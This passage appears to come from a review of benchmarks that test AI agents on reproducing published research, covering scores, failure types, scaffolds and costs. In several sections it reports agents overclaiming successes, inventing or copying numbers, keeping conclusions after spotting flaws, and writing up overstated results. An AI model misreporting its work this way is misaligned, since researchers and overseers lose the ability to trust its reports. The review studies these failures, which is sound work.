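| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 | 66 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| All four | 128 | 73 |

More claims were unsupported than the difference of 55 between the totals suggests, because the DeepSeek agent claimed fewer reproductions than it achieved. Even if the other three agents had claimed all their confirmed runs, at most 65 of the 128 claims were correct, which leaves at least 63, or about half, unsupported.

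Many of these claims may be errors of judgement, such as treating a near miss as close enough. Serious violations were less common. The auditor gave zero points to 55 of the 400 runs (14%) for breaches of integrity, even though the instructions forbid invented numbers and warn the agent that an adversarial auditor will check its work. The strongest agent was also the one that underclaimed, but four agents are too few to show that better models report more honestly. Some of its claims may also be missing because the run had no readable statement.

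Rates are higher in open-ended research, where there is no published number to aim for. *Into the Unknown*, a study by Lee and colleagues, found that 114 of 135 AI-written papers failed on integrity. Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed this part of the review, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Each agent wrote 15 papers, so those three passed on 21 of their 45.

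Salunkhe and colleagues also describe MLReplicate, a 2026 benchmark by Gaddipati and colleagues that grades 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. An automated review accepted ten of them. People then reviewed those ten, and 59% of their reviews identified fabricated or unsupported claims, which doesn't mean that 59% of the papers had them. MLReplicate doesn't check the underlying experiments, and its reviewers could have missed invented results that looked plausible.

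The problem persists in newer models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results.

### How the ICML 2026 challenge checked its claims

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a much larger test, a public challenge to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference. Participants had a coding agent try to reproduce a paper and published a logbook of the agent's experiments, simplifications, failures and results, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (August 2026) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on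 2,226 papers in 19 days.

An LLM judge graded the logbooks claim by claim. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers told the judge not to trust the agents' own assessments and rechecked every alleged falsification. Rechecking these makes sense because a false accusation could damage an author's reputation. But if claims marked as verified were not rechecked, mistakes in the authors' favour are more likely to remain.

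The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

Two teams can get conflicting verdicts on the same claim without anyone cheating or the judge making a mistake. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one participant described a claim that two teams had tested at different values of the same parameter. The judge marked it as falsified for one team and verified for the other, and the participant argued that both verdicts fitted the evidence in the logbooks. On this view, a verdict applies to the logbook rather than the paper. The challenge also gave equal points for falsifying and verifying a claim, so participants had no reason to prefer either outcome.

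The logbooks include openly labelled stand-ins. To test a paper about processing long texts, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten maths problems. The entry describes this as a "toy-scale" test, which earned half the points of a verified claim. The label makes the test's small size clear, but ten maths problems on an unrelated model still provide almost no evidence about the paper.

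Some claims can be checked without running an experiment. *Falsification logbook*, an entry about a test of relational reasoning in language models, rejects six of the original paper's claims by doing arithmetic on that paper's tables. For example, the paper reports a drop of 45%, but the drop calculated from its data is 35%. The calculations take a few seconds and use no language model. An auditor that required a long training log would wrongly dismiss such evidence, so the proof it requires has to depend on the claim.

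### Tracing results in papers by people

RECLAIM requires its agents to link each reported number to the code and the run that produced it. Most published papers by human researchers don't provide these links. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an automated auditor called AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen papers. It could retrieve code for 87 of them, but it could find the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8 papers.

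AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or differences between the code and the paper's description. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. This suggests that the findings are usually justified, but it doesn't show how many problems AuditOwl missed. Missing code also isn't evidence that a result was invented, since the authors may have run the experiment without releasing the script.

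Such gaps are harder to excuse in agent runs, because the scaffold can record every command automatically. A benchmark that keeps these records has evidence that most readers of AI-generated research don't have. Most of the automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined lacked such records, so readers have to rely largely on the system's own report. In RECLAIM, the agents' own reports were wrong in about half of the successes they claimed.

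## Failures in design, code, execution and conclusions

Most failed runs in RECLAIM failed because the agent ran the wrong experiment, rebuilt the method badly, couldn't get the software to work or stopped too soon. These runs involved no breach of integrity. Salunkhe and colleagues counted these failures across their 400 runs, as Kon and colleagues had done for EXP-Bench in 2025.

### Two ways of counting

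Each score in EXP-Bench comes with a short error analysis based on the program's error messages or a comparison with the reference answer. Kon and colleagues extracted 3,238 observations from these analyses. A language model then sorted the observations into 361 types of failure, putting each into an existing category or creating a new one. The researchers warn that some types may overlap.

The full list includes "Missing Setup Script File" twice among the execution failures, and some types, such as "Incomplete AstroCLIP Integration", apply to only one paper. Agents therefore fail in fewer than 361 different ways.

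Kon and colleagues label their percentages only as "prevalence". The entries for design and for execution each add up to 100%, and those for conclusions to about 99%, so each percentage is evidently a share of the failures in its own phase. These are the leading types:

| Phase | Type of failure | Share of the phase's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Required variables omitted | 19.8% |
| Design | Variables incomplete or misclassified | 16.1% |
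| Design | All variables omitted | 13.1% |
| Code | Essential components missing | 39.7% |
| Execution | Environment or dependency misconfigured | 29.4% |
| Execution | Script and file errors | 23.8% |
| Execution | Dependency missing | 11.9% |
| Conclusion | Content missing | 26.2% |
| Conclusion | Results misinterpreted | 19.7% |
| Conclusion | Outcome stated incompletely | 14.4% |

The 39.7% for missing components is not the share of runs that failed this way. It also doesn't show that missing code is more common than a misconfigured environment, although Kon and colleagues conclude from such figures that the most prevalent problems are in the code.

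In RECLAIM, a language model read the record of each run and chose the one label that best described it. The table groups the agents into a weaker pair, on MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.6-27B, and a stronger pair, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. Each pair made 200 runs.

| Label | Weaker pair | Stronger pair | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 23 | 49 | 72 |
| Faithful run, result missed the target | 23 | 53 | 76 |
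| Method rebuilt but never checked | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Wrong experiment | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Wrong released artifact measured | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| Run ended before producing a number | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| Build and dependency failures | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Experiment never launched | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Number copied from the authors' files | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| No label | 12 | 16 | 28 |

The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions, but one of them has the label for a wrong artifact. Salunkhe and colleagues also re-examined 36 labels that were not on the list or contradicted the auditor's verdict, and changed most of them.

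### Planning the wrong experiment

The most common design failure in EXP-Bench is leaving out a required variable, at 19.8%. Kon and colleagues report this category only in their appendix. Their introduction and main summary table give incomplete or misclassified variables (16.1%) as the leading example. In another 13.1% of design failures, the agent omits the variables altogether, so omissions account for at least 32.9%. Some misclassifications may come from errors in the reference answer, as in the yesno task.

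Agents in RECLAIM are told which result to aim for, but in 46 runs they carried out a different experiment. One paper compares methods for finding circuits, the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. The DeepSeek agent had to test one of these methods, but before writing any code it chose another because it was "the cleanest to implement". Neither method had released code. The agent reported the number from the method it chose and never measured the assigned one.

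Agents have more room for this mistake when they design the research themselves. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 100 open research problems from published science, without a prescribed method. An AI judge checked all 800 runs for 45 patterns of failure. In 52.5% of the runs, the agent claimed that an experiment tested a hypothesis when it did not.

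*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a related weakness in two case studies. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to find new approaches after their experiments falsified those hypotheses. The agents handled the engineering without help, including debugging and running large experiments on GPUs.

### Missing and unchecked code

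Missing components are the most common code failure in EXP-Bench. In one case, the agent left out Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, three techniques that make a trained model more robust. In another, it omitted a function that used GPT-3.5 to filter questions. Incomplete data preparation accounts for another 1.8% of code failures. Some agents, for example, supplied only standard configuration files when the task required code to load and normalise a series of measurements.

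The category of missing components is too broad to be much help in improving an agent. It covers anything from a small function to the main method, and the next most common type accounts for only 2.2%.

The most common process failure in RECLAIM occurred in 63 runs. The agent wrote its own version of all or part of the method and didn't check any stage against a number from the paper. In 38 of these runs, the paper had no released code. In the other 25, the agent rewrote something even though the authors had released code.

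Comparing an agent's baseline with the published one is often easy because papers usually print a baseline in the same table as their main result. If the agent's baseline falls well short, something is probably wrong with its data, training or evaluation, and the same fault will affect its results for the new method.

Salunkhe and colleagues illustrate this with a run by the MiniMax agent. The paper it was reproducing reports 61.4% accuracy for the baseline and 65.9% for the new method. The agent's own baseline reached 54.2%, and its version of the new method 40.8%. It recorded these numbers next to the paper's, then kept building on the faulty baseline. This doesn't quite fit the definition of the label, since the agent did make the comparison but failed to act on it.

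Even working code may not match the agent's description of it. Fei and colleagues found that in 72.1% of runs, the code differed from the method described in the agent's report. The evidence of this mismatch was usually in the agent's own folder.

### Software that doesn't run

Dependency problems cause the largest share of execution failures in EXP-Bench, about 44%. These are misconfigured environments, missing packages, version conflicts and faulty imports. Some programs lacked basic machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and Flax. Script and file errors include missing model weights and a request for the model `moganet_tiny`, which the image-model library timm did not recognise.

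Nguyen and colleagues counted runtime errors in ReplicatorBench's social-science replications. A script searched the logs of 19 studies for keywords and sorted the errors by their immediate cause:

| Type of error | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 35 | 4 | 21 | 9 |
| Input data | 124 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Implementation | 33 | 74 | 11 | 25 |
| Timeout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
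| Total | 193 | 78 | 38 | 35 |

The paper says that input data errors were the most common type for all the models, but in its table this is true only of GPT-4o. Across the four models, there were slightly more implementation errors (143) than input data errors (131). The text also gives GPT-4o 211 input data errors, while the table gives 124.

The errors counted here did not always make a run fail, because the agents could read an error message and try again. In one run, GPT-4o specified a version of the SciPy package that didn't work with the installed version of Python. It found a compatible version in the error log, changed one line and got the analysis to run.

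Among the newer agents that Fei and colleagues tested, engineering problems made up only 7.9% of all failures. That share depends partly on how they divided failures into patterns, since only 7 of the 45 patterns concern engineering. But even the most frequent of those seven ranked 26th overall. The agents could also choose their own software for the research problems, whereas an agent reproducing a paper often has to get someone else's working again.

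### Missing and mistaken conclusions

Many of the agents' conclusions in EXP-Bench omit something in the reference answer. One agent left out a comparison of two learning methods, PPO and Q-learning, on training time and scores. Another didn't mention a 1.25% gain on two question-answering tests. In 2.7% of conclusion failures, the agent's answer was an error message. Conclusions are missing partly because of earlier failures, since an agent whose program crashed has no results to discuss.

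Agents can also misinterpret their results. One agent claimed that a mathematical transformation improved a language model compressed to 4-bit numbers. It offered no comparison with the same compressed model without the transformation, so it had no basis for the claim.

Sometimes a program runs normally but the conclusion is still wrong. In a ReplicatorBench case, an agent translated an analysis from R into Python but forgot to load the data. After the program crashed, the agent added a line to load `data_clean.rds`, but the original analysis used `data_clean_5pct.rds`. Both files existed, so the new program ran without an error on the wrong data and led to an incorrect verdict.

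Fewer runtime errors don't necessarily lead to better conclusions. GPT-5-mini caused less than half as many runtime errors as GPT-4o but reached 19 correct verdicts, compared with GPT-4o's 24.

The most frequent failure Fei and colleagues found also concerns conclusions. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw when reviewing its work and then reported the conclusion unchanged. One agent forecasting the energy load of heating and cooling systems discovered that its baseline was broken. It could have fixed this with one line of code, but it left the baseline broken and opened its abstract with a claim that depended on it.

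The 82.5% figure belongs to a group of patterns that Fei and colleagues treat as less reliable. Human annotators find these patterns harder to judge than, for example, a contradiction between a report and a file.

Fei and colleagues attribute such failures to the language models rather than their scaffolds because the same patterns recur in all eight agents. But their experiment can't separate the two, because each model ran under only one scaffold. Six ran under Claude Code, one under Codex and one under Gemini CLI. A scaffold that refused to accept a report until the agent had dealt with the flaws it listed might prevent some of these failures.

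### Failures that persist in stronger agents

Four of RECLAIM's process failures are rarer in the stronger pair of agents than in the weaker pair. Unchecked rebuilding falls from 43 runs to 20, runs that end before producing a number from 25 to 6, build failures from 19 to 5, and wrong experiments from 27 to 19. Measuring the wrong artifact, such as a later version of the trained model or a different part of the dataset, rises from 17 runs to 21, and failing to launch an experiment rises from 6 to 7.

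Individual agents account for much of this pattern. The Qwen agent had 19 of the 31 runs that ended before producing a number, and the MiniMax agent had 11 of the 24 build failures. The Muse Spark agent had 15 cases of wrong artifacts, the MiniMax agent 13, the DeepSeek agent 6 and the Qwen agent 4. With four agents, it is hard to separate general ability from the quirks of one model.

Giving each run a single label also affects the comparison. An agent that can't install the software fails before it can make later mistakes, such as measuring the wrong model. As agents get better at installation, those mistakes may be recorded more often even if agents are no more prone to them.

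Fei and colleagues found a similar split in open-ended research. All eight agents were about equally likely to make claims that their own files didn't support. The rate of invented results varied much more, from 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 for Qwen3.7-Max.

### Faults in the task or the machine

Some failures are caused by the hardware. RECLAIM's machines use ARM processors, for which some software packages have no prebuilt version. This explains five of the MiniMax agent's eight build failures on papers with code and weights. The DeepSeek agent had the same problem and once got around it by building a package from its source code. Another time it wrote its own replacement and tested it on a single example, and the auditor disqualified the run.

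The authors' files can also mislead an agent. For seven RECLAIM papers, the released configuration or model description gives a different setting from the paper, so an agent that trusts the files will measure the wrong thing.

In at least one run, the fault seems to lie in the task. The DeepSeek agent was reproducing a result of CQ-DINO, an object detection system, when the authors' scoring program ran out of memory. The agent split the scoring into groups of 500 categories, confirmed on 3,000 images that this didn't change the scores, and then got 46.3%, the published number. The auditor gave it 4 out of 10 for running the wrong experiment, because the target's configuration describes training the detector and the agent had tested the authors' released weights.

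But the agent never received that configuration. The paper is also in the Run tier, which Salunkhe and colleagues say only requires an agent to run or evaluate what a paper's authors released. It is hard to see what the agent should have done differently.

Some of EXP-Bench's execution failures have little to do with the agent's code. Insufficient shared memory, a warning about running as administrator, Docker failures and a missing access token together make up 4.6%. The larger categories may include more such failures. For example, timm might have failed to recognise `moganet_tiny` because the agent used a wrong name, or because the researchers had masked the file that defines it. Errors in writing the tasks, described earlier, can also look like missing code.

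Strict grading can create apparent failures too. In ReplicatorBench, agents had to search the web for data suitable for a new test of a claim. Depending on the model, they found at least one of the required sources in 11 or 12 of 19 studies and all of them in only 2 or 3. The grader accepts only the sources that the human team used, or known alternative addresses for them, so an agent that found other suitable data could lose points. Still, the agents often missed the human team's sources, which may have been the obvious ones.

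### Stopping early

RECLAIM's failed runs used on average 29% of their available computing time. Across all 400 runs, the agents used 1,888 of 10,208 H100-hours. Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that a lack of computing time did not hold the agents back.

The 29% does not directly measure giving up early, because the allowances are generous. Each run gets 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, the upper limit of its paper's band. The SharpZO experiment needs an estimated 0.07 of its 8 H100-hours, so a perfect run would leave more than 99% unused.

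Early stopping is much clearer in the most demanding band. Four complete attempts at each of its 12 papers would take an estimated total of about 2,590 hours. The agents used about 290, or 11% of that, and only one of the 48 runs succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that experiments needing more computing time are also more complex, since they more often require a full training run. If so, many of these agents failed before the long computation began.

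The 13 runs without any experiment are the extreme case. The agents spent their time reading, downloading and running small tests, then stopped with most of their allowance unused, even though they had estimated that the experiment would fit within it. Ten of these runs were on papers without code.

In other runs, the agent stopped after a disappointing result. The MiniMax agent described earlier, which settled for a partial result of 39%, had 31 of its 32 hours left and estimated that another full experiment would take about 2.1 hours. The DeepSeek agent made a different mistake on a paper about training language models. It had repaired a software fault and checked the repair carefully, but its own time limit cut off the baseline after 205 training steps. It finished without a fair comparison and with almost 59 of its 96 hours unused.

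In EXP-Bench, Kon and colleagues found little correlation between running time and performance. Agents under the OpenHands scaffold often stopped early, while those under IterativeAgent tended to use the full 40 minutes but did worse.

Agents can also lose track of their instructions during long runs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that this happened in its case studies when the scaffold condensed the earlier parts of a run. Time can also be a limit. Salunkhe and colleagues cite NatureBench, which gives agents four hours per task and attributes 24.4% of failed runs to insufficient time or budget.

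### What successful runs did

In RECLAIM, 58 of the 73 successful runs (79%) started from the authors' own main script, compared with 160 of the 299 labeled failures (54%).

The difference is partly due to papers released without code, where agents normally have no authors' script to run and fail more often. Excluding those papers, the script was used in 58 of 60 successful runs (97%) and 160 of at most 208 failed runs (at least 77%). Successful runs were still more likely to use it, but most failed runs used it too.

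Small trial runs, which check that a program works before a long computation, distinguish the two groups less well, appearing in 62% of successes and 49% of failures. A trial run can show that a program starts and finishes, but not that it implements the right method.

Successful agents made more specific checks. As mentioned earlier, when they had to rebuild a method, they first compared the rebuilt part with a number in the paper. They also looked for differences between the released code and the published experiment:

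- The current code for TabDPT, a model for data in tables, loads newer weights than the paper used. The DeepSeek agent found the last version that loads the original ones. It then repaired a crash that affected five datasets, and all four of its results came within 0.002 of the paper's.
- The training script for TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks, accepts a setting of 0.9 but never passes it on, so the program silently uses 0.5. The Muse Spark agent noticed and corrected this. Its five runs averaged 98.90% on the paper's measure, against a published 98.89%.
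- Installing the code for the forecasting model Toto replaced the GPU version of PyTorch with one that runs only on an ordinary processor. The Muse Spark agent caught this in the next round by checking whether PyTorch could still find the GPU.

The TAMI fault produced no error message, so an agent that waited for a crash would have missed it.

Whether these habits cause success is less clear. The DeepSeek and Muse Spark agents achieved 50 of the 73 reproductions, and they may also have succeeded for other reasons. All four agents had the same instructions, so the results don't show whether telling a weaker agent to make such checks would help it.

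## How well agents do, and what changes their scores

Agents now almost always succeed at rerunning working research code. They do much worse when they have to write the code themselves, and how much worse depends on the benchmark, the model and the scaffold. The current scores here are from 2026. The section includes older results as history, or because they come from controlled experiments that nobody has repeated at that scale with newer models.

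### Scores with working code

When CORE-Bench appeared in 2024, the best agent solved about 20% of the tasks at its hard level. In December 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on several benchmarks, announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that this level was no longer a challenge. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors by hand.

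Nadgir and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version, v1.1. Five set-ups using OpenAI models with OpenAI's Codex scaffold each solved 38. The researchers also wrote 19 tasks from other fields, mostly engineering and physics, and two OpenAI models solved all of them. But the researchers had removed five tasks from this set after studying the ones that Codex agents failed, so the corrections were more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

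The same team tested whether agents help people reproduce results from papers that nobody had filtered for working code. Five researchers made 50 attempts across 20 papers, 25 of them with GPT-5.4 under Codex. Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did all the work once a person had started it. The team had no verified answers, so the study measured time but not correctness.

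*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* reports June 2026 results on 221 tasks from 54 papers, averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 under Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. GPT-5.3-Codex under Codex scored 62.1% and 35.8% on the same two measures. It gave no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because an R package was missing or the code pointed to a folder on the original author's computer.

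The same OpenAI model and scaffold solved 97.4% of CORE-Bench v1.1, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 at 92.3%. The two agents ranked in the opposite order on the social-science benchmark, although its tasks are similar. That benchmark's team restricted web access and gave Codex different instructions from Claude Code, which may explain part of the reversal.

### Scores when the agent writes the code

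*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) reported a PaperBench score of 33.7% for AiScientist, a scaffold running on Zhipu AI's GLM-5. AiScientist has a coordinating agent that delegates to specialists, which share their notes and results through files. GPT-5.5 under Codex scored 29.5% in the same test. *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, November 2026) reported 29.9% for a system that plans with Claude Opus 4.6 and codes with the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. AiScientist still had the highest score in *CLEAR*'s comparison.

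In 2025, o1 scored 24.4% and machine-learning PhDs scored 41%. Neither result can be fairly compared with the 2026 scores, because the 2026 teams used GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of o3-mini, and the 41% covers only three of the 20 papers. The models tested in 2026 are older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, so current models might do better.

Falck and colleagues reported in August 2026 that their agent Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks in Replica, the benchmark built from figures. Faraday outscored both on 60% of the 68 held-out tasks, which come from AI work in other sciences. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of the tasks, so Faraday has a clear lead. The lead is small, though, with an average score on the held-out tasks 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

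Faraday's own model has 27 billion parameters and directs GPT-5.5 as a programming tool. GPT-5.5 also powers the judge. Before training, the same model with the same tool scored lowest of all, so the scaffold cannot account for the gain. Falck and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times in response to the judge's feedback, but this barely narrowed the gap.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, tests the newest models. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, and agents have to operate each field's own simulation software. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra met 59.1% of the weighted criteria on average, and Fable 5.1 met 58.2%. The benchmark counts a paper as fully reproduced only if an agent scores above 90%, which GPT-6 Astra did on 13 tasks and Fable 5.1 on 12. On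 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents scored above 90%. The agents scored lowest on showing that their results supported the paper's claim, averaging 43%, compared with about 62% each for building the model and running it.

*PRBench* (March 2026) found the same pattern on 30 physics papers. The best system scored 34% overall, and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish.

### Why the scores don't form one ranking

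| Benchmark | Reported | Agent | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | June 2026 | Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent | 100% | Tasks with all answers right; code supplied |
| Social-science benchmark | June 2026 | Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 93.4% | Single results; code supplied |
| PaperBench | April 2026 | GLM-5, AiScientist | 33.7% | Weighted criteria, mostly for code and execution |
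| RECLAIM | September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% | Papers whose target result the agent obtained |
| PAPERBENCHX | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 59.1% | Weighted criteria |
| PAPERBENCHX | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 14.0% | Tasks scoring above 90% |

The last two rows describe the same attempts, but next to PaperBench's 33.7%, the 59.1% makes antennas look easier than neural networks and the 14.0% makes them look harder. EXP-Bench's best score of 0.5%, from 2025, is lower than all of these largely because the benchmark requires every item to be right.

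Scores from the same field of research aren't necessarily comparable either. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports 50.9% on a social-science benchmark where the agent assesses how reproducible a whole paper is, including papers whose code may be faulty. The 93.4% in the table comes from a different task, in which the agent has to obtain a result that three earlier runs had confirmed.

To find out what raises or lowers a score, researchers have to change one thing at a time. AutoExperiment has the widest set of such experiments, all on models from 2024 and early 2025.

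### Removing code

Kim and colleagues compared how agents did on tasks with one missing function and tasks with two. If an agent restored each function independently with probability *p*, it would solve *p*² of the two-function tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives 0.365² = 13.3%.

| Model | One function removed | Two removed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
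| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

All four models did worse than expected, but the shortfall is small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 9 of 94 tasks (9.6%), while the expected rate of 13.3% would have been 12 or 13 tasks. A difference of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance.

An agent with two functions missing also has to match more experiments, 8.7 on average instead of 6.1, within the same limits of 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 in model fees. The extra experiments and the unchanged limits should both lower its score. The largest paper also makes up a greater share of the pairs than of the single functions, so the expected rate is below 13.3% if that paper's functions are unusually hard.

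Other causes push the expected rate up. An agent may fail to run the experiment or may misreport its output, and this risk applies once per task, however many functions are missing. Suppose the agent avoids both failures 80% of the time and writes each function correctly 45.6% of the time. It would solve 0.8 × 0.456 = 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 0.8 × 0.456² = 16.6% with two.

Most of the drop is therefore expected, because the agent has to get two functions right instead of one. The near-zero scores with five functions missing also fit this explanation, since 0.365⁵ is 0.6%. The experiment shows that scores fall quickly as more functions are removed, but it gives little evidence that each function gets harder to write when others are missing.

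In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues found in September 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best rates for papers with code and weights (41%) and for those without weights (27%), while Muse Spark 1.2 had the best rate for those without code (15%). They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these are not the best rates that current agents could achieve.

DeepSeek's rate fell from 41% to 12% when papers lacked code, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (*z* = 2.7, where values above 1.96 count as significant). Its fall from 41% to 27% when papers lacked weights could be chance (*z* = 1.2). For each of the other three agents, the rates with and without weights differed by at most nine percentage points. Missing code seems to matter more than missing weights, although papers without code may also be harder for other reasons.

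### Adding the paper's text

Having the paper's text made almost no difference to GPT-4o's results in AutoExperiment when one function was missing. Relevant passages that Kim and colleagues selected by hand for each function brought no significant improvement over the full paper.

In the social-science benchmark, adding the PDF raised Claude Code's score from 93.4% to 94.5% and Codex's from 62.1% to 65.4%. Codex benefited most on papers where it had previously produced nothing. The share of papers on which it produced nothing fell from 27.0% to 5.6%, perhaps because the text explained which files to run and in what order.

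The PDF also made agents less likely to report that a task was impossible. Ten tasks had missing data or code, so the right answer was that the work could not be reproduced. Without the PDF, both agents gave that answer every time. With it, Claude Code did so 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. An editor who wants an independent check should therefore withhold the paper's results, even if a few runs fail as a result.

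### Scaffolds and the freedom to act

Kim and colleagues tested whether agents need to choose their own actions. In one version, the model followed fixed steps, searching the paper and code, writing the missing function and running the experiment once. In the other, it could choose what to do next after each step. GPT-4o scored 8.3% with fixed steps and 35.3% with free choice, while o3-mini scored 27.8% and 33.3%.

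The ability to fix mistakes probably explains much of this. The free agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time, but they got the code working in 29.1% of runs and ended up with correct code in 18.6%. A model with fixed steps has no second attempt. More reasoning before writing the code raised o3-mini's score from 8.3% with no reasoning to 27.8% at its best, but o1 never passed 22.2%.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Three of the four scores match 3, 10 and 12 successes on a set of 36 tasks and cannot come from 85 tasks, while GPT-4o's 35.3% fits the full set of 85. If the scores do come from these two sets, the GPT-4o comparison mixes them, and o3-mini's advantage from free choice is only two tasks. The GPT-4o gap is too large to be due only to the difference in task sets.

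An agent's instructions and memory also affect its score. GPT-4o scored 38.9% when it wrote a short thought before each action and could see its full history, but 18.9% when it had to restate a complete plan each time. The second-best combination scored 32.4%, which was not significantly worse than the best (*p* = 0.243).

Newer models' scores still depend on the scaffold. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% under Codex and 51.3% under CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did better under CORE-Agent, with 100%, than under Claude Code, with 92.3%. No scaffold is best for every model, so a leaderboard that uses one for all of them may mostly measure how well each model works with that scaffold.

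Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to find out what the scaffolds changed. With GPT-5.4, CORE-Agent took its answer from an image of a plot in 56% of runs, compared with 1% for Codex. These answers were usually correct after a clean run, but only about half were correct when the agent had given up on the original code. Across all scaffolds, agents that found a fault and repaired it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the program. Agents may rewrite more often on harder tasks, but the gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both.

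On PaperBench, GLM-5 scored 22.6% with the benchmark's basic scaffold and 33.7% with AiScientist. The score fell by 6.4 points when Chen and colleagues removed the shared files that AiScientist's specialists use to pass on their work.

Scaffolds should be compared using the same model. With GLM-5, CLEAR scored 26.4% at $11.95 per paper, and AiScientist scored 33.7% at $12.20. Liu and colleagues present CLEAR as 35% cheaper than AiScientist for a small loss in score, and describe the two as using the same model family, but that comparison is between Claude models and GLM-5.

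### Repeated attempts

Kim and colleagues let two agents try each task five times and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed. This measure, known as Pass@5, raised GPT-4o's score from 35.3% to 48.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31.8% to 42.2%.

GPT-4o solved 48.2% of the tasks within five attempts, so it failed about half of them every time. More attempts help only with tasks an agent can sometimes solve. If GPT-4o's chance of solving each task had been 35.3% on every independent attempt, it would have solved 1 − (1 − 0.353)⁵ = 89% of them within five attempts.

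Pass@5 also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. The benchmark includes the correct answer, which a researcher checking an unconfirmed result wouldn't have. When the models chose among their own attempts, they scored somewhat higher than with a single try but well below Pass@5.

### Compute and cost

All of RECLAIM's agents left most of their GPU time unused, and the weaker ones used less of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26.2% of its allowance, Muse Spark 1.2 used 21.8%, Qwen3.6-27B used 15.6% and MiniMax-M2.7 used 10.4%. They rank in the same order by number of successes. This doesn't show that using more GPU time would help the weaker agents, because an agent that gets its code working has more reason to start a long computation.

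The 396 runs that started cost $4,835, 78% of it for GPU time. That is $12.21 per run, or $66 per confirmed reproduction, including the cost of the failed runs. These figures exclude the cost of grading, and users would still have to find out which runs had succeeded because the agents' own reports are unreliable on that.

Grading an attempt can cost more than the attempt itself. Chen and colleagues put the judge's fees at about $832 for all 20 PaperBench papers, or $42 per paper, while AiScientist's attempts with GLM-5 cost $12 each.

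Longer or more expensive runs don't reliably produce better results. With GLM-5, PaperBench's iterative scaffold, which makes the agent keep working, scored 22.4% at $54.90 per paper, while the basic scaffold scored 22.6% at $4.90. *PAPERBENCHX* reports almost no relationship between an agent's average number of turns and its score (*r* = −0.14). Fable 5.1 took 113 turns per task and GPT-6 Astra took 349, with nearly the same result. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex matched the accuracy of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and cost about 60% less.

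### How uncertain the scores are

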